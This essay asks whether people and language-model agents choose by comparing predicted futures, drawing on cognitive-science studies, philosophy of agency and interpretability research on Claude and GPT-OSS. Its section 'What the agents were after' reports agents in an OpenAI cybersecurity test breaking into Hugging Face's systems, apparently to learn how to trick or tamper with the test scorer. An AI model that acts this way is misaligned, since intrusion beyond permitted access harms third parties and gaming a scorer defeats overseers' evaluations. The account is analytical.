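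Incentives also affect how much people plan. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* notes that the original task gives people little to gain from planning, and Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025), in *When models matter*, argue that the demands of the environment guide the balance between the two strategies. A third strategy lies between these two. In two experiments with people, Momennejad (2017) found signs that people store predictions of which states will follow and look them up later. A person who does this adjusts easily when the rewards change but more slowly when the order of events changes. This is similar to how a program looks up stored results in an endgame table and then compares them.

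### How far ahead people look

The two-step task has only two steps, so it can't show how far ahead people plan. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023), van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues used a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 grid and try to get four in a row. The game is simple to learn but has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ unfinished positions.

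They wrote a program to imitate each player. It scores a position by counting certain patterns of pieces, explores the most promising continuations first and drops those that look bad. To imitate human mistakes, it adds random noise to its scores and overlooks some patterns at random. With settings fitted to each person, it predicted 41 per cent of the moves that 40 people made against one another. Versions without the search predicted people's moves less well. Thirty observers who watched short stretches of play could tell the program's moves from people's only 55.4 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

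The fitted programs looked four to six moves ahead, counting both players' moves. That is more than the players themselves reported, and van Opheusden and colleagues warn against taking the figure too literally. The programs plan their later moves only loosely, and they often keep searching when the search can no longer change their decision. Adding a rule for stopping early lowers the estimate.

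The measured changes in planning depth are more trustworthy than the measured depth itself. Over five sessions, 30 people improved by about 90 points on a rating scale like the one used in chess. The researchers attribute 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking less. Depth also rose with practice among 1,000 users of a mobile app. When another 30 people had 20 seconds a move instead of 5, they planned more deeply but played no better, perhaps because they also overlooked more.

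People who have never played a game before look less far ahead. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 302 people play one another at unfamiliar variants of noughts and crosses, once each. A program that looks only one step ahead, and rates each move by how much it helps its own side or blocks the other, predicted people's moves better than a program that looks about five steps ahead. It also did better than random play. Its predictions were less accurate in games where completing a line loses, and towards the end of a game the programs that look further ahead predicted moves about as well.

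A program can predict people's moves without working the way they do. But in an eye-tracking experiment with ten players, the squares that the program examined overlapped a good deal with the squares that the players looked at. So people do seem to compare possible futures in these games, though only a few moves deep and with lapses. This makes it harder to use the selection definition to separate people from programs, because the evidence that people meet the definition is that they behave like a program that meets it.

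### Good enough, habit and a pair of bets

Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, argued in the 1950s that people usually *satisfice*, which means they take the first option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. One of his examples is somebody selling a house, who sets an acceptable price and takes an offer that reaches it.

Satisficing can coincide with optimising. Suppose that one offer arrives each week, that every price between £200,000 and £300,000 is equally likely, and that each week on the market costs £2,000. The best acceptable price $r$, in thousands of pounds, is the one at which the expected gain from waiting another week equals the cost of waiting:

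$$\frac{(300-r)^2}{200}=2\quad\Rightarrow\quad r=280$$

A seller with this threshold waits five weeks on average and clears £280,000 after costs. One who sets the threshold at £260,000, because a neighbour got that, waits half as long and clears £275,000. Both accept the first offer that meets their threshold, so we can't tell from that rule alone whether a seller is optimising. Once the threshold is set, neither seller needs to imagine next week's offer, because they only have to compare the current offer with a stored number, as a thermostat does with temperature.

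Habits involve even less comparison. In *The Pull of the Past* (2011), Neal, Wood and colleagues gave cinema-goers fresh or week-old popcorn. People who usually ate popcorn at the cinema ate about as much when it was stale, although they didn't like it. They ate less of the stale popcorn when they had to use their other hand. Evidently they could take its taste into account, but they didn't do so when eating with their usual hand at the cinema.

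Other experiments challenge the idea that people have a stable criterion at all. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published the classic one in 1971. One pair of bets was:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 99% to win $4 | 1% to lose $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% to win $16 | 67% to lose $2 | $3.94 |

Lichtenstein and Slovic asked people which bet in each pair they would rather play and, separately, how much they would sell each one for. Of 173 people, 127 set a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

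If the prices are honest, no single ranking allows a person to choose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot. Choosing the safe bet ranks it at least as high as the long shot. An honest price is the amount of money the person values as much as the bet, and more money is better, so pricing the long shot higher ranks it higher. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the effect came from careless answers to questions about imaginary bets. They repeated the experiment in 1979 with real money, and the effect persisted. People who had chosen the safe bet put a higher price on the long shot about 70 per cent of the time.

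The usual explanation is that people who set a price start from the amount they could win, while people who choose pay more attention to the chance of winning. If so, they are still ranking possible outcomes, but their criterion changes with the question. The selection definition requires only "some criterion", so a defender could count each answer as a separate act of selection. That saves the definition, but people ascribe goals mostly to predict what somebody will do when the question is asked differently, and treating each answer separately gives up that prediction.

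### The best that a limited mind can do

A common reply to this evidence is that people do optimise, but under limits of time, memory and attention. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian gave an exact version for machines in 1995. Let $\Pi_M$ be all the programs that machine $M$ can run, and let $V(\pi)$ be how well things go on average when it runs program $\pi$. The machine is *bounded-optimal* if it runs

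$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi_M}V(\pi)$$

Bounded optimality takes the maximum over programs, whereas the expected-utility rule takes it over actions. For a slow machine with little time, the best program may be a habit or a short lookup table, and someone who runs that program is bounded-optimal without comparing any futures. The reply therefore keeps the word "optimal" by applying it to the method of choosing, but it no longer requires the agent to compare futures.

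It also risks becoming untestable, because a theorist with enough freedom to invent costs can make any behaviour optimal, just as one can by inventing utilities. If people eat stale popcorn, the theorist could say that the effort of noticing the taste outweighed the benefit. If they reverse their preferences, the theorist could say that consistency takes too much thought.

The claim becomes testable when researchers set the costs and benefits in advance and then vary them. *Environmental stochasticity reduces human planning effort* reports that people switched to simpler ways of choosing as the environment became more random and precise comparisons became less likely to help. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* applies the same idea to chess, where a player should think longest when more thought is most likely to improve the move. In *Adaptive planning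 depth in human problem-solving*, people traced a path on a phone to collect gems. In some puzzles, going to the nearest gem each time was enough, while others required a plan for up to eight gems. A person who plans efficiently should plan further ahead only in the harder puzzles.

But these predictions are about how people *adjust*. The claim that people do as well as anyone with their brains could is much stronger, and nobody has a list of all the programs a brain can run. The players with 20 seconds a move thought more and gained nothing, which doesn't look like the best use of their time. A defender of the stronger claim can suggest that the players expected to gain, and this may be true, but someone would have to measure that expectation separately.

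It is better to drop the word "optimal", because if it means the best, some programs meet that standard more readily than people do, as they also do in noughts and crosses. A program that solves the house seller's equation sets the threshold at exactly £280,000 every time, and few human sellers would.

### Choosing the criterion

The definition could still separate people from programs if it required an agent to choose the criterion as well as the option. A chess engine ranks moves by the scoring function it has, whereas people can ask whether they care about the right things.

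A tax lawyer in her thirties who has a place on a midwifery course has to compare two possible lives, each decades long. She can save some effort by ignoring the months before the course starts, which will be the same either way. *It will be worth it, in the end* includes this kind of shortcut in its model of long-range choices. In its example, Alice is deciding whether to move to the US in one year or to Australia in two, so she doesn't need to think about the first year. The lawyer still has to decide what to judge the later years by.

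The lawyer likes the standing that her job gives her, and she wishes she didn't. Frankfurt would say she has a first-order desire for standing and a second-order desire that the first not determine what she does. He calls someone with no such second-order preferences a *wanton*. A wanton acts on whichever desire is strongest and doesn't care which one that is. Frankfurt counts animals and very young children as wantons, and thinks some adults may be too.

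A wanton can be intelligent and careful. A wanton lawyer could put both careers into a spreadsheet, forecast income and working hours for thirty years, and choose the career with the higher total. She would fully meet the selection definition. If Frankfurt is right about what a person is, the definition describes something people share with wantons and leaves out what makes someone a person.

Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order desire is only another desire, and asked why it should have special authority. Suppose the lawyer is ashamed of enjoying her standing only because two friends made fun of it at dinner. Her wish not to care about her standing may then be less her own than her enjoyment of it. Second-order desires let her judge her first-order ones, but they can equally be silly or copied from other people.

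**When neither is better.** Suppose she decides not to count standing. Law then offers income and difficult problems, midwifery offers births and night shifts, and she can't say that either career is better. They aren't equal either. If they were, any improvement to law would make it better than midwifery, but an extra £500 a year from the law firm would improve law without making it the better career.

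The philosopher Ruth Chang concludes that two options can be *on a par*, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Other philosophers conclude from the same argument that the lawyer might not know which career is better, or that "better" might be vague in the way "bald" is, as John Broome holds. If Chang is right, the expected-utility rule can't represent the choice, because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

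Chang thinks that a person in this position can commit herself to one option, and that the commitment itself gives her a reason for it. The lawyer makes herself into someone for whom midwifery is the thing to do. This sounds like something no program could do, but part of it is easy to imitate. A program could score the careers under two sets of weights and declare a winner only if both agree:

| | Weights 1 | Weights 2 |
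|---|---|---|
| Law | 8 | 6 |
| Law with £500 more | 8.1 | 6.1 |
| Midwifery | 5 | 9 |

The weights give conflicting rankings of law and midwifery even after the raise, so the small improvement doesn't settle the choice for the program, just as it doesn't for the lawyer. The program could then pick midwifery and add to the weight of whatever favours midwifery in later decisions. Chang could fairly say that this is only a coin toss that affects later decisions. But then she needs to explain what else happens when the lawyer commits herself. The lawyer can't have found a better reason, because there was none to find.

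**When the choice changes the chooser.** L. A. Paul's problem, from her book *Transformative Experience* (2014), is that some experiences teach people what they could not have known beforehand and also change what they care about. Becoming a parent is her best-known example. The lawyer has never delivered a baby, so she doesn't know what it would be like for her, and ten years of doing it may leave her with different values. Suppose that the two careers would score as follows:

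| | By her present values | By the values that the career would give her |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 7 | 8 |
| Midwifery | 5 | 9 |

Her present values favor staying in law, but if she becomes a midwife, she will probably be glad she did. The selection definition requires a criterion for ranking the futures but doesn't specify whether it should reflect her present values or her later ones. Richard Pettigrew has proposed using a weighted average of a person's values at different times. If her present values get weight $w$ and her later ones $1-w$, law is worth $8-w$ and midwifery $9-4w$. She should then become a midwife if $w$ is below one third, but she still needs a way to choose $w$.

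Paul would object to the numbers in the second column, because the lawyer can't find them out. The lawyer could ask midwives, or look at how many leave the profession. Paul's reply is that this tells her what being a midwife is like for other people, and that a survey is a strange way to choose one's own life. Paul suggests that the lawyer ask instead whether she wants to discover who she would become. The lawyer can ask that, but doing so doesn't make her fit the definition any better. If Paul is right, a person in this position can't do what the definition requires, because she can't evaluate one of the futures.

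### Where revision stops

In all three versions, the lawyer steps back from a criterion and judges it. If she judges it by a further criterion, the same question arises about that one, and so on. If she uses no further criterion, her values have changed, but it is hard to see in what sense she chose the change. A head injury can also change what someone cares about, and nobody counts that as a higher form of agency.

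A person with a finite life can't choose every standard by a further one, because the series would never end. At some point she relies on a standard she didn't choose in this way, which might have come from her parents, her temperament or human evolution. Having chosen all of one's criteria therefore can't separate people from programs, because people haven't done it either. Galen Strawson uses a similar regress to argue that nobody is ultimately responsible for what they do, but the point about programs doesn't depend on that stronger conclusion.

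Philosophers have tried to find a defensible place to stop. Frankfurt thought that a person can identify with a desire so decisively that no further question arises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two later proposals. David Velleman looks for a motive that an agent can't disown, and suggests the desire to act in accordance with reasons. That may well be a good stopping place, since anyone who wants a reason to give up this desire already has it. But nobody selected this criterion from a list. Michael Bratman relies instead on a person's policies about which desires to count as reasons. These policies help keep a life coherent over time, and a person can re-examine them. Alfred Mele doubts that any such attitude could play the agent's role, since it is people who deliberate and decide, not their desires.

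Another way to avoid the endless series is to use each criterion to correct the others, with none ranked above the rest. The lawyer's love of difficult problems makes her doubt her sentimental picture of midwifery, her wish to be useful makes her doubt her love of problems, and she adjusts each until they fit together tolerably. People probably decide in roughly this way. But the criteria she ends up with depend on the ones she started with and on how readily she gives them up, and she chose neither.

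A program can do the same things in a small way. Suppose a delivery company's software scores routes by time, fuel and lateness. Once a month it tries several sets of weights on past orders and keeps the set that would have led to the fewest complaints. It has then used a further criterion, the number of complaints, to revise the one it uses to score routes. In a more serious version from 2018, Zhongwen Xu, Hado van Hasselt and David Silver described programs that learned to play Atari games while adjusting how heavily they discounted later rewards, which is part of the definition of what they were meant to maximise. The researchers supplied the test that guided the adjustment. These programs satisfy the amendment if an agent only has to revise its criterion by a further one. Neither they nor the lawyer satisfy it if the agent must also have chosen the last criterion.

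A program that strictly followed the selection definition would seldom rewrite its objective in earnest, because it would have to judge the new objective by the old one, and a future self with different aims usually does worse by that standard. Steve Omohundro made this argument about AI systems in 2008. In the lawyer's table, likewise, a life as a midwife scores 5 by her present values and a life in law scores 7. When people do change their deepest values, it is often because they took a job or had a child. They have then departed from the definition, so it is odd to offer the change as its highest example.

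The lawyer can still change her criteria in many more ways than the delivery software can. The software can change three weights, but it can't take the drivers' sleep into account unless somebody gives it a way to represent sleep. The lawyer's idea of a good life included nothing about births until a friend's labour went badly and a midwife stayed with her all night. A program whose criteria were sentences instead of three numbers could also add a new criterion like this.

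## A language-model agent and the goals ascribed to it

A language-model agent is a program whose instructions, aims and notes are mostly sentences. Somebody gives it a task in ordinary words, such as finding a software bug, and it works by itself, sometimes for hours. Companies that build such agents define them differently. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, compare two definitions. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic describes systems in which a language model directs its own process and use of tools. Neither definition mentions comparing possible futures, so a system could fit both without meeting the selection definition.

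### One token at a time

At the centre of the agent is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word or part of a word. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, use the example of "The cat sat on the", after which the network gives some probability to "mat", some to "banana", and so on. It does this by computing a score $z_i$ for each token $i$ and turning the scores into probabilities:

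$$P(i)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The operator sets the temperature $T$. Suppose a commuter asks for advice, and the reply so far reads "You should". If "take" scores 2, "walk" scores 1 and all other tokens have negligible probability, "take" has a probability of 0.73 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability rises to 0.88, and near 0 it is almost 1. A simple program then samples a token, meaning that it picks one at random according to these probabilities. It adds the token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text.

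The formula has the same form as the one for the mouse at the fork, but its scores measure how well a token continues the text, not how good an outcome like getting the cheese would be. Picking the highest-scoring token is therefore not yet picking the best future. Similarly, the chess network that copied Stockfish ranked moves without predicting where they led.

Developers shape the scores in two phases. In the first, they run the network on huge amounts of existing text, and an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters so that the token that came next in the text gets a higher probability. In the second, the network generates responses, people or other AI systems rate them, and the algorithm makes highly rated responses more likely. For some tasks, such as programming, an automatic test can rate the responses.

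Developers turn the model into an agent by adding a program that carries out its commands. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, for example, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) had models stack simulated blocks. A model writes some reasoning and then a command to measure block A. The program carries out the command and adds the result, 9.65 centimetres, to the text, and the model continues from there. The model's parameters normally stay the same throughout the task, so anything the agent finds out has to be stored in the text or in files it can reopen.

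### Where a comparison could happen

On the process reading, the agent selects only if some part of it compares predicted futures. The comparison could occur in the network, the text or the surrounding program, since all three are parts of the agent.

The easiest place to look for predicted futures is the model's written reasoning. A model that writes "if you walk, you will probably get wet; if you take the bus, you may be late" has written down two of them, which the network takes as input when it produces the next token. This is much like a person working out a decision on paper. But to count as choosing, the reasoning has to affect the action, and text that describes a calculation can be wrong about it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, and it replied that it had added the ones, carried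 the 1 and added the tens. When they traced the network, they found that one pathway estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. The model gave its explanation after the answer, so the error doesn't discredit reasoning that comes before an action. An experimenter can test whether such reasoning matters by changing a sentence in it and seeing whether the action changes.

A comparison could also happen inside the network, before it produces any text. This is harder to establish, for the same reasons as with the chess networks.

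Training also involves comparison, when a rater prefers one response to another. But the rater compares finished responses, and after training the network may produce the kind of response that raters liked without comparing alternatives itself. The selection would then have happened before the network was used, as it did with the thermostat's designers.

There may also be no comparison anywhere. Replying "you're welcome" to "thank you" doesn't require considering alternatives. One agent could do all of these within a single task, so the answer may differ from one action to the next. The same is true of a person who plans a journey carefully and then walks to the station out of habit.

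### A rhyme chosen in advance

The best evidence that a language model represents a future internally comes from poetry. Lindsey and colleagues built a more readable stand-in for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024. The stand-in contains 30 million "features", many of which activate for a recognisable concept, such as a particular word or a rhyming sound. The researchers used the stand-in to guess how the model produced a text, then tested the guess by strengthening or suppressing features in the real model.

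Lindsey and colleagues gave a language model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the first word of the second line. The researchers had expected it to improvise until the end of the line and only then find a rhyme, since it produces one token at a time.

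When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a different line that led up to "habit", so the planned word affected the words before it as well as the ending. Steering the features at other points in the text didn't change the ending. They then inserted a planned word from elsewhere, either "rabbit" or "green", into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with that word in 70 per cent of cases. With "green" inserted, for example, it followed "The silver moon casts its gentle light" with "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

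These experiments support a stronger conclusion than the rat recordings, because Lindsey and colleagues changed the representation and the behaviour changed with it. However, they found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or their method may miss some plans. They estimate that the method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the examples they present are the successes.

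It is less clear that the model *compares* "rabbit" with "habit". Both words were active, and Lindsey and colleagues describe the model as considering several possibilities in advance. But the stronger candidate could have won without any comparison, as might also have happened in the chess network. In the verse about the moon, the model wrote towards the inserted word "green" even though it doesn't rhyme with "light". The intervention may just have been strong enough to override everything else, but the result looks more like a guided missile with a new target than like a chess engine, which would have scored "green" and rejected it. The rhyme seems to affect which candidates become active in the first place, rather than being used to check them later.

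### A map of the grid

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model whose parameters OpenAI has published, as an agent moving through grids. The model received the whole grid as text, including the walls, its own position and a goal square, and moved one step at a time. The grids measured from 7 to 15 squares a side and ranged from open floors to mazes.

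On average, 97.3 per cent of the model's moves were optimal on the smallest grids and 78.7 per cent on the largest. All of its moves were optimal on open floors, but only two thirds were in mazes. Rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference, so the model wasn't relying on a habit such as going right.

To find out what the model represented, Arghal and colleagues trained a small separate network, called a probe, to predict the contents of each grid square from the model's internal values. These values held a rough map of the grid. Before the model began reasoning, the probe got about 75 per cent of the squares right. It placed the goal less than two steps from its true position on average, even on the largest grids.

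Arghal and colleagues checked the model's wrong moves against the map decoded from it. On average, 58 per cent of them would have been optimal if the map had been accurate. They conclude that many failures come from a poor picture of the grid rather than a lack of interest in the goal. The distinction is sensible, since a person who walks the wrong way because of a bad map is still trying to get to the station. But with only four possible moves, two of which are often equally good, a fair number of wrong moves would look optimal on an inaccurate map by chance. The real grid also predicted the model's moves slightly better than the decoded map did. When the researchers allowed several possible positions for the model and the goal, the map accounted for more of the moves, but allowing more positions also makes more moves count as correct.

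They also looked for plans in the model's internal values. A decoder could read the model's next move from these values 42 per cent of the time before the model reasoned and 66 per cent of the time afterwards. The improvement isn't surprising, since by then the model may already have written down which way to go. The result for longer plans is more interesting. Using the values from before the reasoning, the decoder got all of the first five moves right in 7.3 per cent of cases, whereas guessing would succeed in about 0.1 per cent.

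Being able to read a plan from the network doesn't prove that the network uses it. Arghal and colleagues replaced the model's internal values with values from a grid where the goal or the model was in a different place. The model's moves changed only when they replaced the values in all the layers at once, and they leave open whether the plan causes the moves. They also didn't test whether the model considered and rejected a second route, so the experiment doesn't show that the model chooses between routes.

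### Whether models do their best

The grid experiment mixes up two things, how well the model can find its way and how much it uses that ability. Everitt and colleagues tried to separate them. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and they measure it as

$$GD=\frac{R_{\text{actual}}-R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{able}}-R_{\text{random}}}$$

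where each $R$ is an average result. $R_{\text{actual}}$ is what the model achieves, $R_{\text{random}}$ is what random actions would achieve, and $R_{\text{able}}$ is what the model would achieve if it made full use of its abilities. If a model builds towers of 17 centimetres, random stacking gives 15, and the model has the ability to reach 18, it scores 2/3. A clumsy model that does as well as it can scores 1.

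In the simplest task, the model had to build the highest possible tower from two of three to five blocks. Each block was between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and each measurement had a random error whose typical size was a tenth of the block's height. The model could take any number of measurements and average them to reduce the error. For a 9-centimetre block, the typical error is 0.9 centimetres with one measurement and 0.3 with the average of nine. To find $R_{\text{able}}$, Everitt and colleagues first asked the model only to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 attempts at the tower with errors of that size, always stacking the two blocks that seemed tallest.

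They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, all released in 2024 or early 2025, and most fell short of full goal-directedness. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, and two of the readings were 10.17 and 10.29 centimetres, far too close to tell apart given the error. It then wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each block, but that it would proceed for now, and it built a suboptimal tower. The better option was there in its written reasoning, and it did something else. (People who have promised themselves to check an invoice twice will recognise this.)

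Goal-directedness differed from ability. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building an arrangement they were given, but did no better than the other models when they had to find the arrangement themselves before building it. The models ranked in roughly the same order across the four main tasks. This order also largely matched their ranking in a separate test, in which a tower fell partway through and the model could rebuild it or give up. Telling one model to "really go for it" improved its results, but they still fell short of what its abilities allowed.

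These numbers depend on the assumption that a model tries at least as hard on a small task as on a large one. If it put too little effort into both, its measured ability would be too low and its score too high. The numbers also depend on the model understanding how the small tasks fit together, though Everitt and colleagues found from the logs that models nearly always did. The eight models are now old, so their scores don't show how current agents behave.

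A low score might also mean that the model was pursuing another goal. Everitt and colleagues measured only how far a model pursued the goal in its prompt, but they point out that developers may also have trained it to keep its answers short and finish quickly. A model that measures each block once might therefore score low because it is trying to finish quickly.

### Three meanings of "it has the goal"

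When people say that a language-model agent has the goal G, they can mean any of three things:

| Meaning | How to check it | In the couplet about the carrot |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt asks for G | Read the prompt | Write a line that rhymes |
| Training rewarded G | Look at how developers trained the model | Continue text accurately; give responses that raters like |
| A state inside the system represents G and guides what it does | Change the state and see whether the action changes | End the line with "rabbit" |

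The three usually agree, so people seldom need to distinguish them. But inserting the word "green" changed the ending the model represented, and the model wrote towards that new ending even though the prompt still asked for a rhyme and the training was the same. Somebody who knew only the prompt and the training would have predicted the wrong line.

In some grids, Arghal and colleagues also placed a key that opened nothing. The prompt gave the model no reason to fetch the key, yet the model picked it up in 17 per cent of its attempts, and three quarters of the model's wrong moves were towards the key. When the key lay on one of two equally short routes to the goal, the model collected it about two thirds of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that training had left an association between keys and progress in games. That is a guess, and even if it is correct, it wouldn't mean that training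 had rewarded fetching useless keys. Their probe for the grid's contents had no category for keys, so they can't tell whether the model represented the key as something to get.

The second meaning doesn't imply the third, though the two are easily confused. Natural selection favoured people who liked sugar, but somebody eating a biscuit isn't usually trying to store fat for the winter. Training can likewise reward a result without producing a system that represents that result and aims at it. The system may have learned something that merely accompanied the result during training, and may then behave differently in situations where one occurs without the other.

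Which meaning of "goal" matters depends on what one wants to do. A user unhappy with the results should look first at the prompt. A developer who wants the next model to behave better needs to know what training rewarded. Predicting how the agent will behave in a situation that neither the user nor the developer foresaw requires the third meaning.

### What the agents were after

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to the news site The Decoder, OpenAI said they did it to steal solutions to the test. But METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with Redwood Research and concluded that the agents seemed to have done it mainly to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked, not to get the answers.

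These two descriptions of the motive lead to different predictions, so it matters to whoever has to prevent the next incident which one is right. An agent that wants the answers has no reason to continue once it has them, and better protection for the answers would stop it, but an agent that wants to know what the scorer will accept may continue even after it has the answers.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) bases the finding on what the agents wrote in their reasoning about why they were joining in. The most common reason they gave was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it or tamper with it. Some gave other reasons, such as finding the solution to a particular task.

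The finding is about having a goal in the third sense. In the first sense, the agents' goal was to solve the exercises in the test, but METR describes a different motive. Reading the agents' reasoning can't settle what training had rewarded. A natural guess is that training had often rewarded whatever an automatic scorer accepted, which in most exercises would coincide with solving them. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to investigate, in serious incidents, what "motives" were behind the behaviour and how training and the conditions of use produced them.

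The agents' reasoning mentioned the scorer before they acted, and their actions fitted that reasoning. This is better evidence that they had this goal in the third sense than an explanation produced afterwards would be, like the one about adding 36 and 59. But investigators who arrive after the event can only read the reasoning. They can't change it to see whether the agent then acts differently, as Lindsey and colleagues did with the rhyme. METR's statement that the attack *seemed* to have this motive is about as strong as such evidence allows.

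The problem Rajcic and Søgaard raised about the mouse and the mozzarella also applies to these agents. "Learn how the scorer works", "get a passing score" and "finish the task" would each account for much of what the agents did. The first may be a means to the second, and the second to the third. It helps that the agents sometimes write down what a step is for, which a mouse can't do.

### Sampling and choosing

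Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, thinks that talk of motives and choices in language models is a mistake, at least if it implies that they could be responsible for anything. His argument runs as follows:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can make commitments.
2. Making commitments requires *intrinsic intentionality*, which means having states that are about something for the system itself, and the capacity to regard one's actions as one's own.
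3. An agent of this kind has free will in the sense that matters for responsibility.
4. Language models have neither intrinsic intentionality nor the capacity to regard their actions as their own.
5. They are therefore not suitable subjects of moral responsibility.

A thermometer shows what Keshet means by intentionality that isn't intrinsic. A reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned, but it hasn't made a mistake the way a person does when they think there is a dog in the yard and there isn't. Keshet puts language models in the same category. They turn an input into probabilities learned from data, and a random draw selects the output. The draw makes the output vary, but nobody has weighed the alternatives or vouches for the result.

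Keshet is right about the random draw. A chess engine that uses radioactive decay to break ties doesn't become a better chooser by doing so. But sampling doesn't prevent choosing either. If the operator sets the temperature close to 0, the randomness almost disappears, while the network's processing before the draw stays the same. If a language-model agent chooses anything, it does so in the processing that leads up to each draw, or over the hundreds of tokens in which it writes out two plans and then follows one of them. Keshet also says that training doesn't involve sampling. That is true of the first phase, when the network learns from existing text, but in the second phase the network has to generate responses by sampling before anybody can rate them.

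The argument relies mostly on describing the model as a mechanism that turns inputs into probable outputs, but a brain can be described in the same way. Signals arrive from the eyes and ears. Billions of neurons pass them on, each firing with a probability that depends on the signals it receives and the strength of its connections. Evolution and experience have set those strengths, and some of the firing is random. Eventually certain muscles contract, and a person says "I promise". This description is crude, but a more detailed one would still be about cells and chemicals, not promises, reasons or commitments.

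Keshet can't reply that brains contain something no physical description would capture, because he says he is neutral on that question and allows that intrinsic intentionality may be physical. He therefore has to accept that a system can make commitments even if a description of its smallest steps leaves them out. So when a description of a language model's smallest steps leaves out commitments, that doesn't show that the model makes none.

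Another of Keshet's reasons is that a model trained only on text knows words by their relations to other words, as if somebody tried to learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary. The philosopher Stevan Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. Keshet says that models that also process pictures or sound still have this problem, because they often neglect the picture and rely on the text. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that there is strong evidence that language models do represent the world. In one experiment they discuss, researchers trained a model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without the rules or a picture of the board. A probe could then read from the model's internal values whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. An agent also has a connection with its surroundings that a plain text model lacks, because a measurement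 such as the block's 9.65 centimetres comes from the block itself and may affect the agent's next command.

The brain comparison doesn't answer one of Keshet's points. In its first phase of training, a model learns to write what people would probably write, and people often write "I promise". That explains the words well without assuming any promise, so they are poor evidence of one. With people, we look at what they do afterwards. Keshet observes that a model may say in one conversation that people should keep promises and in another justify breaking them, with no capacity to reconcile the two. Researchers can test this claim about behaviour, and it is a much better argument than the one about sampling. Goldstein and Levinstein treat this question as open. They think that behaviour in games suggests that models have plans, but they aren't sure that what models write is stable enough for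 goals to be the best explanation of it.

A defender of language models could point to agents that keep a list of tasks in a file, check it after every step and cross off what they have done. Keshet would presumably reply that the agent doesn't own the list. If no behaviour could ever count as owning it, he needs to explain how we know that other people own their commitments. But his conclusion is about responsibility, which the selection definition doesn't cover. Even if nobody should blame a language model for what it does, it may still compare two futures before acting, as a chess engine does without owning any commitments.

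### A history of its own

van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, also concluded that language models weren't agents, but they meant the models of that time and thought that better systems might qualify. They wanted a threshold that people and the higher animals pass without any mention of life or consciousness. In their view, an agent is a system that things can be *up to*. It is up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off the table, but not whether it sheds hair.

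For van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, what is up to an agent depends on its surroundings, the ways it can act, and its accessible history, meaning what that individual has learned and achieved. All three influence what it does and which goals it forms, and its actions and goals change them in turn. The role of history is unusual: a cat that once got attention by breaking a glass may do it again, while another cat may not. A single-celled organism is not an agent on this account, because its reactions depend on what kind of organism it is and not on its own experience. This would exclude *E. coli*, which Barandiaran and colleagues count as an agent.

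A bare language model has trouble with the history condition because its parameters stay fixed after training and, unless somebody supplies the earlier text, every conversation starts from the same point. A million people can use the same model at once without their conversations affecting one another. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil thought that combining two existing designs could help. One gave simulated characters a memory of what had happened to them, and the other, called Coscientist, connected a language model to the tools of a chemistry laboratory.

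Today's agents often have something like both a history that affects what they do and goals that they form. An agent that keeps notes on which repairs failed last week, and tries something else this week, has such a history. Whether it also forms goals in the required sense is harder to judge, because the user normally provides the main one. The 2024 verdict was therefore about a kind of system that developers have since changed in the ways van Lier and Muñoz-Gil proposed. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil also took the fact that models of that time invented false answers as a sign that they weren't agents. This seems a weak sign, since people with memory disorders sometimes invent answers too, and they are still agents.

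### Pulling in one direction

Keshet's model with two opinions about promises has a problem that the selection definition doesn't cover. Suppose someone asks an agent to make a website both faster and more attractive. In the morning it compares several changes, finds that smaller pictures would speed up the site most, and shrinks them. In the afternoon it compares changes again, finds that larger pictures would look best, and enlarges them, which returns the site to its original state. Both times it predicts the results of its options, ranks them and takes the best one.

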